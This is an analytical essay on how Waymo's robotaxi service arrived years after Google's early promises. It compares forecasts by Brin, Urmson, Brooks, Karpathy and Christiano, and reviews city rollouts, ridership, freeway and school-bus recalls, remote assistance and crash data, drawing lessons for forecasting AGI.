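# Waymo's slow path to commercial robotaxis and what it implies for AGI timelines

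## What Google promised and when Waymo delivered

Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, sells taxi rides in cars with nobody in the driver's seat. Google started the project in 2009 and made it a separate company called Waymo in December 2016. By November 2026 Waymo was selling more than half a million rides a week in American cities. People also cite its history when debating when artificial general intelligence will arrive, because Google publicly announced dates for its cars early on and missed the best known of them. Some conclude that self-driving has still not arrived and that forecasts of general AI deserve the same distrust. Others conclude that self-driving came late but is real, so a missed date is poor evidence that a technology will fail.

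Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people can do, though definitions vary and arguments about AGI sometimes depend on which one is used. An AGI timeline is a forecast of when AGI will exist, best stated as the probability that it will exist by a given date. A robotaxi is a car that carries paying passengers with no human driver on board. SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from 0 to 5. A Level 4 car drives itself within set places and conditions, and a Level 5 car drives itself anywhere a person could. Waymo's robotaxis are Level 4. They accept trips only within a mapped zone called the service area. When the software can't determine with confidence what to do, the car can request remote assistance, which is advice from staff elsewhere.

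### Brin's remarks of September 2012

On 25 September 2012, California governor Jerry Brown rode to Google's headquarters in a self-driving Toyota Prius with Google co-founder Sergey Brin and signed a law on the testing of such cars. A reporter asked Brin how long everyday people would have to wait. The fullest account of his answer is a story by the news service IDG, which a trade website reposted as *Google Is Known for Setting Ambitious Targets for Itself*. Brin said that Google's engineers were already testing the cars, that the company hoped to let more employees try them within a year, and that he hoped for broader use "within several years after that". He said he did not want to "overpromise", and joked that the engineers in the audience looked stressed by the question. He then made the prediction that people remember, that you could "count on one hand the number of years" before "ordinary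 people" would experience the technology.

The local paper, Mountain View Voice (2012), has nearly the same sentence without the word "ordinary", and says a "broad subset" of employees would first test the cars in the next year. By contrast, Chea (2012), in *California governor signs driverless cars bill*, reported for the Associated Press that Brin expected autonomous vehicles to be commercially available within a decade. Neon Tommy (2012), a student news site, reported the remark about one hand but added that Brin would not say when regular consumers could get the cars. Within weeks, Nextgov's *Google's biggest innovation, according to Google, is its robot cars* (2012) reported a broader prediction from Brin, robot cars "for everyone" in five years.

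A first ride, a commercial product and a car for everyone are three different events that could easily arrive decades apart. The IDG and Associated Press accounts are compatible if Brin meant a first ride within five years and a commercial product within ten. This reading is a guess, but it fits the hedging around the famous sentence better than the Nextgov version does.

The cars had covered about 300,000 test miles, and their longest stretch without a "safety-critical intervention", a moment when the human at the wheel had to take over to avoid danger, was about 50,000 miles. Brin said that was not good enough and that there were never enough "nines", the computer industry's count of reliability, in which 90% is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three.

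One dangerous failure per 50,000 miles, about four years of driving for an average American, may be respectable for a prototype but would be much worse for a fleet. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, puts Waymo's driverless mileage in late November 2026 at 6 million miles a week. At that failure rate, a fleet that size would have 120 dangerous failures a week, with nobody in the front seat to intervene. The number at 2012 standards would be even higher, because 50,000 miles was the best run, not the average.

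The 2012 cars also handed control back in construction zones, which annoyed Brin, who recalled telling the car, "No, you drive!", according to The Day's *Google’s Brin joins California Gov. Jerry Brown at driverless car law signing* (2012). The new law required a licensed person behind the wheel. Brin arrived in a supervised car, but the service he went on to describe, for people who were blind, too young, too old or too drunk to drive, needed a car that could drive without supervision.

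### The dates that followed

Google's staff kept making forecasts, and most are easier to score than Brin's because they were more specific. In January 2015 Chris Urmson, who then ran the project, told reporters in Detroit to expect real people using the cars on public roads in two to five years. The cars would still be test vehicles, and Urmson gave no date for mass use, according to Claims Journal's *Google Expects Driverless Cars on Public Roads in 2 to 5 Years* (2015). This forecast came true near the early end of its range, in April 2017, when Waymo invited residents of the Phoenix area to apply for free rides in test cars with an employee in the driver's seat.

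Urmson's other forecast that year proved too optimistic. At the TED conference, he said his 11-year-old son could take his driving test in about four and a half years, and that the team was "committed to making sure that doesn't happen", according to MyJoyOnline. In October a journalist asked when people would be able to buy a self-driving car. Levin (2015), in *Google's self-driving cars are coming sooner than you think*, reported that Urmson indicated a four-year horizon and mentioned his son again, now 12: "My goal is for him not to need a driver's license." Californians can get a licence at 16, so both remarks pointed to 2019. At the end of 2019, Waymo had still not opened a driverless service to the general public.

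Levin noted that most car executives at the time thought a commercial autonomous car was a decade or more away. They were right to expect a long wait for a car that a family can buy and sleep in on the way to work. The wait for a robotaxi ride, however, was five years from October 2015, much closer to Urmson's four than to the executives' ten.

A year later Dmitri Dolgov, by then the head of the technology, explained the delay to Korosec (2016) in *Google's Self-Driving Cars Have More Driving Experience Than Any Human*. He said Google had solved the first 90% of the problem within two years and had spent most of its time since on the last 10%. That last part included construction zones, hand signals from cyclists, emergency vehicles, and rare events. One car had encountered a woman in a wheelchair chasing a turkey, and the team had to rehearse events this rare in simulation.

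The percentages are figurative, since nobody had measured what 100% would be, but the dates are informative. The project began in 2009, so the first 90% was done around 2011. When Brin spoke in September 2012, the team was perhaps a year into the remaining work, which took about nine years to produce a public driverless service in a single metropolitan area. Parts of that work are still unfinished. Construction zones were a known weakness in 2012 and were on Dolgov's list in 2016. *What California regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026) reported that Waymo was barred from California's freeways in November 2026, partly because its cars had driven into a construction closure.

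Korosec also reported that Google hoped to commercialize the technology by 2020. Waymo narrowly met that target. It began charging for rides in Phoenix in December 2018, with employees at the wheel, and opened a driverless service there in October 2020.

Urmson left Google in 2016 and co-founded Aurora, another self-driving company. By June 2019 he was forecasting a gradual rollout. Slashdot's *How Close Are We to Self-Driving Cars, Really?* quotes a Slate interview in which he expected small deployments of "a few hundred or a few thousand vehicles" within five years. He expected self-driving cars to be in a handful of cities and towns in about five to ten years, and everywhere in about 30 to 50. Commenters on the Slashdot item complained that experts had been saying "five years out" since 2012, and one blamed Brin.

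Urmson's near-term forecast held up well. Five years later, in June 2024, Waymo had several hundred cars and was carrying passengers in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. In November 2026 it recalled 4,488 cars, a number FutureSearch uses as the size of the fleet. His long-term forecast extends to between 2049 and 2069, so nobody can judge it yet.

The forecasts of something small and bounded (test rides, a first commercial service, a few hundred cars) came true on time or nearly so, while the forecasts of a change in how everybody lives did not. This doesn't establish a general rule, because there are few forecasts, they come from two or three people on one project, and the cautious ones were mostly made later, after more years of testing. Urmson's two 2015 forecasts are the best evidence that scope mattered, because he made both within ten months and only the modest one came true.

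### City by city

In October 2020 Waymo began letting anyone hail a car with no one at the wheel in some of Phoenix's suburbs. It could not sell such rides freely in a second city for almost three years. In August 2023 California's utilities commission allowed it to charge for driverless trips throughout San Francisco at any hour, and in June 2024 Waymo dropped its waiting list there. It opened its Los Angeles service to everyone in November 2024, then added Austin in March 2025 and Atlanta in June, both through the Uber app.

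That made five markets in under five years. Waymo then added about twice as many in the first ten months of 2026. Miami became the sixth in January, according to Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026). In late February Waymo opened several cities at once, including Dallas. Fintool, a financial data site, headlined this as Waymo's largest single-day rollout, to ten US cities. Nashville came next. In April, Pichai (2026) counted eleven cities in all, six of them new since January, in *Q1 2026 earnings call*. Compton (2026) reported in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* that Denver, San Diego and Tampa brought the number to 14 at the start of September. FutureSearch counts 15 by late October.

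A count of open cities can mislead, because some opened at first only to invited riders. Dallas opened in February to people on an interest list. Waymo admitted nearly 150,000 riders from that list before opening the service to everyone on 4 August, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026), a series of short company notices. San Diego and Tampa went through the same stage in six weeks, between early September and mid-October. San Antonio, which had opened by April, opened to everyone on the same October day as those two, according to another notice in *From the road* (2026). San Francisco had opened to everyone ten months after the commission's vote. The invitation stage can now be short, but it was much longer in San Antonio than in San Diego or Tampa.

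The zones also differ in size, and they keep growing after launch. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the expansion took place in one week of October 2026, across Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the San Francisco Bay Area. People who live just outside a zone still can't get a robotaxi at home, even if their city is counted as having the service.

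### Rides per week

The number of rides is a better measure of how much the service matters to people than the number of cities. In May 2023 Waymo was giving the public about 10,000 rides a week. By April 2025 it was giving 250,000 paid rides a week, a 25-fold rise in 23 months, or a doubling about every five months. Alphabet reported more than 400,000 in early February 2026, and Waymo announced 500,000 in late March, so the last doubling took eleven months. Percentage growth had slowed considerably, though Waymo added slightly more weekly rides in those eleven months than in the previous 23.

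Waymo's publicly reported weekly volume did not change after March. On the *Q2 2026 earnings call* in July, Pichai (2026) told investors about a new Waymo vehicle but gave no weekly figure. FutureSearch notes that Alphabet gave none in October either. In mid-November the company still described its volume as more than half a million a week, the same round number as in March.

Waymo's ridership has probably grown since then. California requires robotaxi companies to report their trips, and *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) gives a September total of 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state, or about 357,000 a week. If the national total were still 500,000 a week, California would account for 71% of it, and Waymo's eleven cities in other states would average only 13,000 rides a week. That seems low for a group that includes Phoenix, Austin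 and Atlanta, although it is possible for cities that had opened recently or only to invited riders. FutureSearch estimates the true national total at between 550,000 and 700,000, partly because weekly driverless mileage rose by about half between the second quarter and late November. But mileage is an unreliable guide to ridership because, by Hubbard's reading of the California data, Waymo now drives nearly half its miles without a passenger.

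In May 2026 the Miami Herald reported that Waymo aimed to pass 1 million paid rides a week by the end of the year. FutureSearch considers that highly improbable. Its forecast for the next figure Waymo or Alphabet reports has a median of 650,000, with a one-in-ten chance of more than 880,000. Waymo looks likely to miss this date too, though its business is many times larger than it was in 2023.

### How late was it?

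The answer depends on which event counts as arrival, and the candidates follow from the different versions of what Brin said.

The most generous delivery date is April 2017, when free test rides met the literal wording of Brin's promise but little more. They let ordinary people experience a self-driving car, four years and seven months after the press conference. Few people would count them as delivery, because an employee sat in the driver's seat and Brin had talked about carrying passengers who could not drive at all.

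The Phoenix service of October 2020 is the first event that matches both the wording and the intent of the sentence. A stricter standard might be a service open to anyone across a whole major city, which Waymo met in San Francisco in June 2024, since the 2020 Phoenix zone covered only suburbs. If the standard is a service that a fair number of Americans could come across, the threshold might be ten cities, which Waymo reached in February 2026, although several were still admitting riders by invitation. The strictest test is Urmson's 2015 hope that people would no longer need a licence, which is closest to the robot cars "for everyone" in the Nextgov report and has not happened. If Urmson's later forecast of 30 to 50 years is right, it will have taken 7 to 11 times as long as the five years in the headlines.

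The table divides the time from September 2012 to each event by five years, the most Brin could count on one hand. A ratio of 1 means the event came on time. The last column instead uses the ten years in the Associated Press report, which makes the Phoenix service two years early. The bottom row runs to December 2026.

| What counts as arrival | When it happened | Years since September 2012 | Divided by five | Divided by ten |
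|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any driverless service open to the public | October 2020 (Phoenix) | 8.0 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| A major city open to all | June 2024 (San Francisco) | 11.7 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| Service in ten US cities | February 2026 | 13.4 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| No one needs a licence | Not yet | 14.2 so far | At least 2.8, and rising | At least 1.4, and rising |

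## The case that self-driving has still not arrived

People who think self-driving has not arrived care most about the last row of that table, in which nobody needs a licence. They accept that Waymo sells rides, but they think the promise was a machine that replaces human drivers, and that a few thousand cars with helpers on call fall well short of it. They add that if AI still can't do this one job properly, it is probably not close to doing every job. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, and Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, both argue this way, but they predict quite different dates for AGI.

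### Brooks's lower bound

Brooks has worked in AI since 1976, and one of the companies he founded has put 55 million cleaning robots in homes. In *AGI Has Been Delayed* (2019), he used driverless cars to estimate the earliest that AGI could arrive. He argued that a human-level AGI could drive at least as well as a person, but a car doesn't need general intelligence to drive itself, so self-driving should arrive no later than AGI. He used Urmson's forecast that self-driving would take 30 to 50 years, which put the earliest possible date for AGI between 2049 and 2069.

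Brooks relied on Urmson because the head of a self-driving company had every reason to be optimistic. He wanted to temper the expectations of people such as the 37% of respondents at a 2018 conference who expected human-level AI within five to ten years, and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expected it by 2029. He also called a group of 18 experts "wildly optimistic", though their average guess was 2099. A lower bound of 2069 can't show that 2099 is too early, so this criticism depends on Brooks's further belief that driving is a "very low bound" on AGI, with a great deal left to do afterwards. He answered 2200 in the same survey and later wished he had said 2300.

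The main dispute is over what Urmson meant by 30 to 50 years. A commenter under the post quoted several interviews in which Urmson expected small deployments within five years and then a "phase in over the next 30 to 50 years". On that reading, Urmson was forecasting how fast the cars would spread, whereas Brooks's argument depends on when machines will be able to drive. Replacing a country's vehicles can take decades after that. Brooks replied that the commenter was "mining words" and that Urmson clearly meant Level 5 was 30 to 50 years away, with earlier services confined to limited areas.

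The commenter seems right about what Urmson meant, because "phase in" refers to adoption. Brooks was right about the near term. The commenter took Urmson to be forecasting tens of thousands of driverless cars within five years, but by mid-2024 Waymo had several hundred.

Another difficulty, which the exchange didn't address, is that Urmson's forecast presumably didn't account for AGI. Somebody who expects AGI in 2035 also expects a machine that can drive anywhere by then, and will reject the 30-to-50-year forecast before accepting Brooks's conclusion. So the argument mostly persuades people who already trust driving forecasts more than AGI forecasts. That was sensible in 2019, since engineers had been testing cars on roads for years and nobody had anything comparable for AGI.

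### What Brooks counts as driverless

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published a long list of dated predictions, and he has scored them every January since. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) wrote that Waymo "looks to have a shot at succeeding", a much warmer assessment than he gave in 2019. But he also argued that the meaning of "self-driving" had changed from a car with no driver, on board or remote, which people pictured a family owning, to a taxi service. His scoring category "hemming and hawing" covers cases where something seems to have arrived but people behind the scenes are doing part of the work.

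In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, a mid-2026 post, Brooks listed three groups of people who support Waymo's cars. Customer agents talk to passengers. Other staff tell the cars what to do, such as ignore a dead traffic light or turn left instead of right. Gig workers hired through an app called Honk go to the cars for tasks like shutting a door that a passenger left open.

Brooks has changed his own criteria a little. In a 2019 post, he set three conditions for an autonomous taxi: no safety driver, a paying public that chooses its destination, and ordinary streets shared with human drivers. Waymo has met all three since it opened in Phoenix in 2020. It has not met another requirement in the post, that people can go anywhere an ordinary taxi would take them. Brooks's main complaint now is that the cars rely on remote help. This was not one of the three conditions, although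 he may have thought "truly autonomous" covered it.

Brooks has also relaxed his standard for one prediction, even though this made it more likely to fail. He had predicted that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028, and he now counts services like Waymo's. He expected Waymo to be in ten cities by the end of 2026 and didn't see how it could quintuple that number in a year. It was in 15 by late October, so it would need to more than triple, which still looks very unlikely. Another of his predictions is harder to defend. He said that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, even in a restricted area, and he still lists this as open. Many people in San Francisco would say they already use one, and the prediction holds only if "driverless" or "arbitrary" is read strictly.

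### Karpathy's march of nines

Karpathy's argument about engineering effort explains why a technology can look finished ten years before anyone can sell it. He made it in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. Around 2014, a friend at Google took him for a ride around Palo Alto in one of the company's self-driving cars. The drive was perfect, and he thought the product was very close.

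He now explains the mistake by saying that, in his experience, each additional nine of reliability takes the same amount of work. Going from 90% to 99% removes nine failures in every hundred attempts, which anybody would notice. Going from 99.9% to 99.99% takes just as much work but removes only nine in every ten thousand, too few for a visitor to notice on a test ride.

This is why a good demonstration is weak evidence. Suppose one car completes 90% of its drives without a failure and another completes 99.999%. A single perfect ride favours the better car by odds of only about 1.1 to 1, because both cars usually provide one. Karpathy could not have told from his ride in 2014 which kind of car he was in.

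Karpathy estimated that his team at Tesla got through two or three nines in about five years, or roughly 1.7 to 2.5 years per nine. At that pace, a system that starts with one nine and needs five would take seven to ten years. He did not say how many nines are needed, and Tesla was building a different product from Waymo's. Still, about ten years passed between his ride and the day Waymo opened to everyone in San Francisco. His view that each nine takes equal work is an impression from one career and may not hold elsewhere. Even if it does, a larger team or better tools could speed up the later nines.

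Karpathy said this experience had fed into his AGI timeline. How many nines a product needs depends on how much harm a failure can do. People can use a tool that is right 90% of the time if they can easily discard its mistakes, but a car can injure someone. Karpathy puts serious software in the same group as cars, because one bad error can expose the personal data of millions of people. He thought AI agents that a company could use in place of an employee or an intern would take about a decade, so until around 2035. He said the number came from intuition, built up over some 15 years of watching predictions fail. His estimate is at least 14 years earlier than Brooks's limit, so a person can believe that self-driving hasn't arrived and still expect something close to AGI fairly soon.

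When Patel asked why self-driving had taken a decade, Karpathy objected that it hadn't happened yet. He meant self-driving at scale, when people no longer need a licence. He called the deployments minimal and uneconomical, and said of the human drivers, "we've moved them to somewhere where you can't see them". He granted that the technology had "crossed a threshold where it kind of feels real". He also said that he knew nothing about the specifics of Waymo and favoured Tesla's approach, so his remarks about Waymo's operations deserve less weight than his account of the work at Tesla.

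### Where the decade went

Brin's figure from 2012, a best run of 50,000 miles, allows a rough check on the nines. Patel's benchmark for people was one mistake every 400,000 miles, or every seven years. The ratio of 400,000 to 50,000 is 8, and the base-10 logarithm of 8 is 0.9, so the cars were about one nine short of human drivers. (Patel's two figures don't agree for a typical American, who would need some 32 years to drive 400,000 miles. Using seven years of typical driving instead, the gap shrinks to a quarter of a nine.)

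At Tesla's pace of about two years per nine (a tenfold gain in reliability), Google should have had a robotaxi around 2014 or 2015. The public didn't get one until October 2020. Some of that gap arises because the estimate uses 50,000 miles, which was the best run, not the average. If the average was a tenth of that, which is a guess, the cars needed one more nine.

Matching human drivers was probably not enough either. Waymo now says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, a figure repeated in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). That is a factor of 20, or another 1.3 nines. The total gap is then a little over three nines, which would take five to eight years at Tesla's pace, close to the eight that Waymo took. The sum mixes interventions, mistakes and serious crashes, so it shows only that the march of nines is roughly consistent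 with the record.

Measured progress depends heavily on which events are counted. California's utilities commission counts any contact, however slight, as a collision. By Hubbard's figures, Waymo reported 201 collisions in the state in the third quarter of 2026, or one every 166,000 miles. By that measure, the cars have improved by only half a nine over Brin's best run.

Brin's number also didn't account for situations that a car with nobody in it has to handle sensibly by itself. In 2012 the car could hand control back to a person at a construction zone, and a calm takeover didn't count as a safety-critical event.

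### Freeways, school buses and floods

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025 and has had to stop them twice since. It described the first round of problems in a filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In April 2026, Waymos in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones on six occasions. The company restricted freeway driving while it made changes. Then on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. The software had failed to recognize the zone or had given too much weight to avoiding some other hazard.

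Waymo took its cars off freeways and recalled 3,871 of them. The defect was in software and Waymo owns the cars, so it carried out the recall by updating them, and finished by the end of June. The update was meant to help the cars recognize construction zones better and slow down when they detected a possible one. Freeway rides resumed in late July, according to *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026).

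Waymos then repeated the same failure, entering closed freeway lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports from the recall notice that the company updated the software again on 6 November, and that within days three more cars drove into coned-off lanes. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling its driverless operations there an imminent hazard to public safety. The department also cited a car that had tried to pass highway patrol vehicles while they held back traffic. Waymo stopped freeway rides in all its other markets too.

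On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, each of which appears to cover all 4,488 of its cars. One was for cars that failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand, which Waymo had already fixed. The other was for how the cars handle closed lanes, and Waymo's only remedy so far is to keep them off freeways. It reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents.

Those eleven incidents took place over 40 days. At FutureSearch's estimate of 6 million miles a week, the fleet drove about 34 million miles in that time, so it entered a closed freeway lane about once every 3 million miles. That distance is 60 times the best run Brin reported in 2012, and the regulator still found the cars too dangerous for freeways. Most of the miles were probably on city streets, where this failure can't happen, so the rate per freeway mile is higher. Because the fleet is so large,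 even a failure this rare happened about twice a week.

As on freeways, Waymo's fix for school buses may have failed. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because cars that had stopped for a school bus could set off again while the bus's lights were still flashing, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Cars kept passing stopped buses. In November 2026 the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, and most of the violations had come after the update, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo issued another recall in May 2026 because on faster roads its cars might slow down for a flooded lane without stopping, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

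These incidents support the sceptics' case better than arguments about the definition of "driverless" do. An ordinary driver knows what a row of cones means, but Waymo has now tried twice to teach its cars to handle closed freeway lanes and has had to keep them away from the closures instead.

### Remote help

The cars also need remote assistance, and they stopped for it 161,824 times in California in the third quarter of 2026. Hubbard puts this at about 4 stops per 100 rides, or 4.9 per 1,000 miles. Nearly half the miles had no passenger, so if the stops were spread evenly across all miles, about 2 per 100 rides would have happened with a passenger aboard.

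Judging by these figures, Karpathy seems to have overstated the extent to which Waymo has merely moved its drivers elsewhere. A Waymo covers about 190 miles a day, so one stop per 206 miles is roughly one per car per day. A taxi driver who had to phone for advice once a day would still be doing nearly all of the driving. But the cars do need the help, and the rate per mile didn't fall between the second quarter and the third.

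Requests for help can also arrive all at once. On 20 December 2025 a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked a person to confirm. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to the company, and the requests came in faster than staff could answer them. Brooks describes intersections blocked by waiting Waymos. The company paused its service and said it would change the software so that the cars could act more decisively in a power cut. Brooks compares the confirmation request to a debugging feature that engineers would normally have made unnecessary before deploying at scale.

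### Costs and the size of the fleet

Brooks expects the rate of human intervention to decide whether robotaxis make money, but empty driving also matters. In the third quarter, 47.9% of Waymo's California miles had no rider aboard, up from 41.1% in the second. Total mileage rose 18% while rides fell 3%, so each ride took about 8.2 miles of driving, up from 6.7. Hubbard suggests several causes, including a fleet that grew faster than demand, preparation for new areas, and the after-effects of the first freeway stop. All of these could be temporary. Meanwhile, Waymo pays for electricity, wear and remote staff on miles that earn nothing, which fits Karpathy's judgement that making the service economical will be "a slog".

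A company with cheap and reliable driverless cars would presumably build many of them. In 2018 Waymo announced deals for up to 20,000 Jaguars and up to 62,000 Chrysler minivans. Eight years later its fleet is 4,488 cars, about 5% of that total. Americans have about 280 million registered vehicles, so Waymo's share is 0.0016%. To reach 1%, its fleet would have to double more than nine times. Waymo's share of all driving is larger, closer to 0.01%, because each of its cars covers about 70,000 miles a year, more than five times what the average American drives.

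The fleet's size measures how far the cars have spread and only indirectly how well they drive. Urmson's 30 to 50 years had the same weakness as evidence in Brooks's argument. The fleet's size does show how much of the effort now rests on one company. Cruise, owned by General Motors, was the first to run a regular service in downtown San Francisco. In 2023 one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had just hit, and Cruise was not entirely open about its safety problems. General Motors suspended the service late that year and disbanded it in December 2024. Brooks counts only Waymo and Amazon's Zoox as serious contenders in the United States, with Zoox a very distant second. He thinks the whole endeavour there will stop if both fail.

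## The case that self-driving came late but is real

People who think self-driving has arrived can point to passengers who cannot drive themselves, the group Brin had in mind in 2012. When Waymo opened to everyone in Nashville in June 2026, James Brown, president of Tennessee's National Federation of the Blind, said in a Waymo notice that every ride in his life had depended on someone else, and that "Waymo changed that". Waymo says that since September, 13- to 17-year-olds in Nashville have been able to hail a car by themselves through a parent's account, as they already could in Phoenix. Urmson's son, who was 11 in 2015, is now too old for a teen account. Waymo chose the testimonials, but a car that needed a driver to supervise it would have been no use to these passengers.

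On this view, Google was right that self-driving cars would work but wrong about when. Testing this means asking how far off a sensible forecaster would have been and whether the cars drive well enough to count as self-driving.

### Christiano's bets

In early 2016, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, bet at even odds that self-driving ride services would be available in ten US cities by July 2023. He then made about a dozen similar bets, because everyone disagreed with him. He put the probability at 60% in April 2016, at 50 to 60% in mid-2017 and below 50% by 2018. He lost the bets in July 2023 and examined his forecast that month in an essay, *Self-driving car bets*.

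When the deadline came, he thought Phoenix was the first city that might qualify, and only since 2022. San Francisco still had a waiting list. His losses look worse than they are because his dozen bets were all on the same event, so they amount to one forecast.

Christiano concluded that he should have said 30 to 40% on the evidence he had in 2016. He had spent only 10 to 20 hours on the subject, ten cities was a lot, and the experts knew about obstacles that they couldn't easily put into words. But he also thought 10% would have been about as unreasonable as 60%. Judged only by the result, a person who said 10% did better than one who said 30% or 60%, because they had given a 90% chance to what happened. Still, the person who said 30% had given it a 70% chance, and the ratio of 90 to 70 is too small to show which of those two had better judgement.

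His argument against 10% was that the date depended on things nobody could predict well, such as the pace of technical progress and a pandemic that set back ride-hailing. Later events support him. Waymo reached its tenth metropolitan area in February 2026, almost ten years after the first bets. If a forecaster in 2016 had correctly guessed a median of ten years and been two-thirds sure of being right to within a factor of 1.8, a bell curve on a logarithmic scale would have given about a 30% chance of reaching that point by July 2023. To go as low as 10%, the forecaster would have needed to be two-thirds sure of being right to within a factor of 1.3, which is a lot of confidence about a technology ten years away.

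Christiano also disputed that everybody had been wildly optimistic. Almost everyone he talked to thought 50% was too high, and the three who worked on self-driving cars thought it was crazy. He attributed the reputation for optimism to vague headlines, Elon Musk, and company valuations, which even a modest chance of success could have justified. His acquaintances are a small sample, but Levin likewise reported that most car executives in 2015 expected to wait a decade or more. Urmson, who ran the leading project, is a clear exception.

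He also concluded that there is a big gap between "pretty good" and "actually good enough". He had underestimated it when he looked at self-driving from outside, and he had made similar mistakes about machine learning before he had worked in it for years. He expected the gap throughout the field, but thought people should stay very uncertain about how long it takes to close. Karpathy's march of nines describes the same gap and adds a rough estimate of the work each step takes.

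Finally, he decided to give more weight to sceptical priors, the starting assumption that an ambitious technology will take longer than people hope. He called this a small update, because someone who gives predictions 60% odds should expect to be wrong four times in ten, and he thought his other AI predictions had been too cautious about as often as too bold.

He still gave about a 30% chance to transformative AI by July 2033, meaning systems with as much economic impact as cheap simulations of any human expert. He expected such systems to transform human life completely, for better or worse. Because he defined them by their economic impact, they would not have to match experts at everything. He told a reader that he expected them to be weaker than people in some respects and stronger, faster or cheaper in others.

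### The follow-up forecast

Another reader asked whether Christiano would take the same bet again at even odds, with a deadline of July 2028, and he said yes. His median estimate was that members of the public would be able to hail a self-driving car in ten of the 50 largest US cities in 2.5 years, or about the end of January 2026. He warned that he knew nothing about the field beyond public announcements, and that he had raised the estimate from two years within a minute of posting it.

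The table counts Waymo's cities that are among the 50 largest in the Census Bureau's July 2025 population estimates. The dates come from Waymo's notices, including *Ready to Ride* (2026) for the February launches, its list of updates for Nashville's first riders, and *Florida's New Way to Ride* (2026) for Miami. Orlando also opened, but the table excludes it because it ranks 58th.

| Date in 2026 | What changed | Large cities with any public riders | Large cities open to everyone |
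|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January | Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta already open | 5 | 5 |
| January | Miami admits first riders | 6 | 5 |
| 24 February | Dallas, Houston and San Antonio admit first riders | 9 | 5 |
| 7 April | Nashville admits first riders | 10 | 5 |
| 15 April | Miami opens to everyone | 10 | 6 |
| 25 June | Nashville opens to everyone | 10 | 7 |
| 4 August | Dallas opens to everyone | 10 | 8 |
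| 20 August | Houston opens to everyone | 10 | 9 |
| 2 September | Denver, San Diego and Tampa admit first riders | 13 | 9 |
| 14 October | San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa open to everyone | 13 | 12 |

If invited riders count, the tenth city came on 7 April, a little over two months after Christiano's median. If the service has to be open to everyone, it came on 14 October, eight and a half months after. The stricter count is closer to what he meant, because in 2023 he described Waymo as close to offering public rides in San Francisco, where people from a waiting list were already riding. (Waymo's Phoenix and Bay Area zones also reach into Mesa and San Jose, which are both large enough to count separately. Including them would move the two dates to February and August.)

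The event took about 3.2 years on the strict count, compared with his median forecast of 2.5. That was a good forecast for someone with no inside knowledge, though again too early, and one forecast is little evidence of skill. He would easily have won the bet for July 2028.

Some of his original bets set a harder condition, requiring the service to cover more than half of the commutes in each city. His median estimate for ten cities meeting that condition was 3.5 years, or about the end of January 2027. Waymo looks very unlikely to meet it by then. Its San Antonio service began with about 60 square miles, no highways and no airport, according to Axios' *Waymo launches driverless car service in San Antonio* (2026). That area is 12% of the city's land. Waymo has since added the airport, but its cars are off freeways in every city, and many commuters would not accept a much slower route.

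### Crashes compared with human drivers

The case also depends on how often the cars crash, since a company could open in 15 cities with cars that drive badly. Waymo publishes a crash comparison covering 271.3 million rider-only miles, its term for miles without a human driver in the car. The data run to June 2026 and come from the Phoenix, San Francisco Bay, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta metropolitan areas.

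Waymo counts its own crashes using the reports it must file with NHTSA, the federal car-safety regulator. It calculates the human crash rate by dividing the number of passenger vehicles in police-reported crashes by the miles people drove in the same counties, excluding freeways. It then gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because busy districts have more crashes. Waymo also raises the human rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to police, but makes no such adjustment for serious injuries. A crash counts if it hurt anybody, inside or outside the Waymo, regardless of who was at fault.

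On this measure, Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, and human drivers would have had 3.77. That is 82% fewer, or 841 crashes avoided. For crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, the reduction was 95%. The published figures imply about 3 such crashes, while people driving the same distance would have had about 58. Chance alone can't explain the difference, even with so few crashes. With a count of three, the usual 95% range for the underlying average goes up to about nine, which would still be a reduction of roughly 85%.

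Nearly half of the avoided injury crashes were collisions with other vehicles at intersections. Waymo's cars had 15 of these, while human drivers would have had 404. The smallest percentage reduction was in front-to-rear crashes, where Waymo's cars had 88 instead of the 169 expected of human drivers. These include crashes in which another driver hits a Waymo from behind, which better software can only partly prevent.

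California's figure of one collision every 166,000 miles looks much worse because it includes any contact. Excluding collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, 41% of those Waymo reported to NHTSA changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mile per hour.

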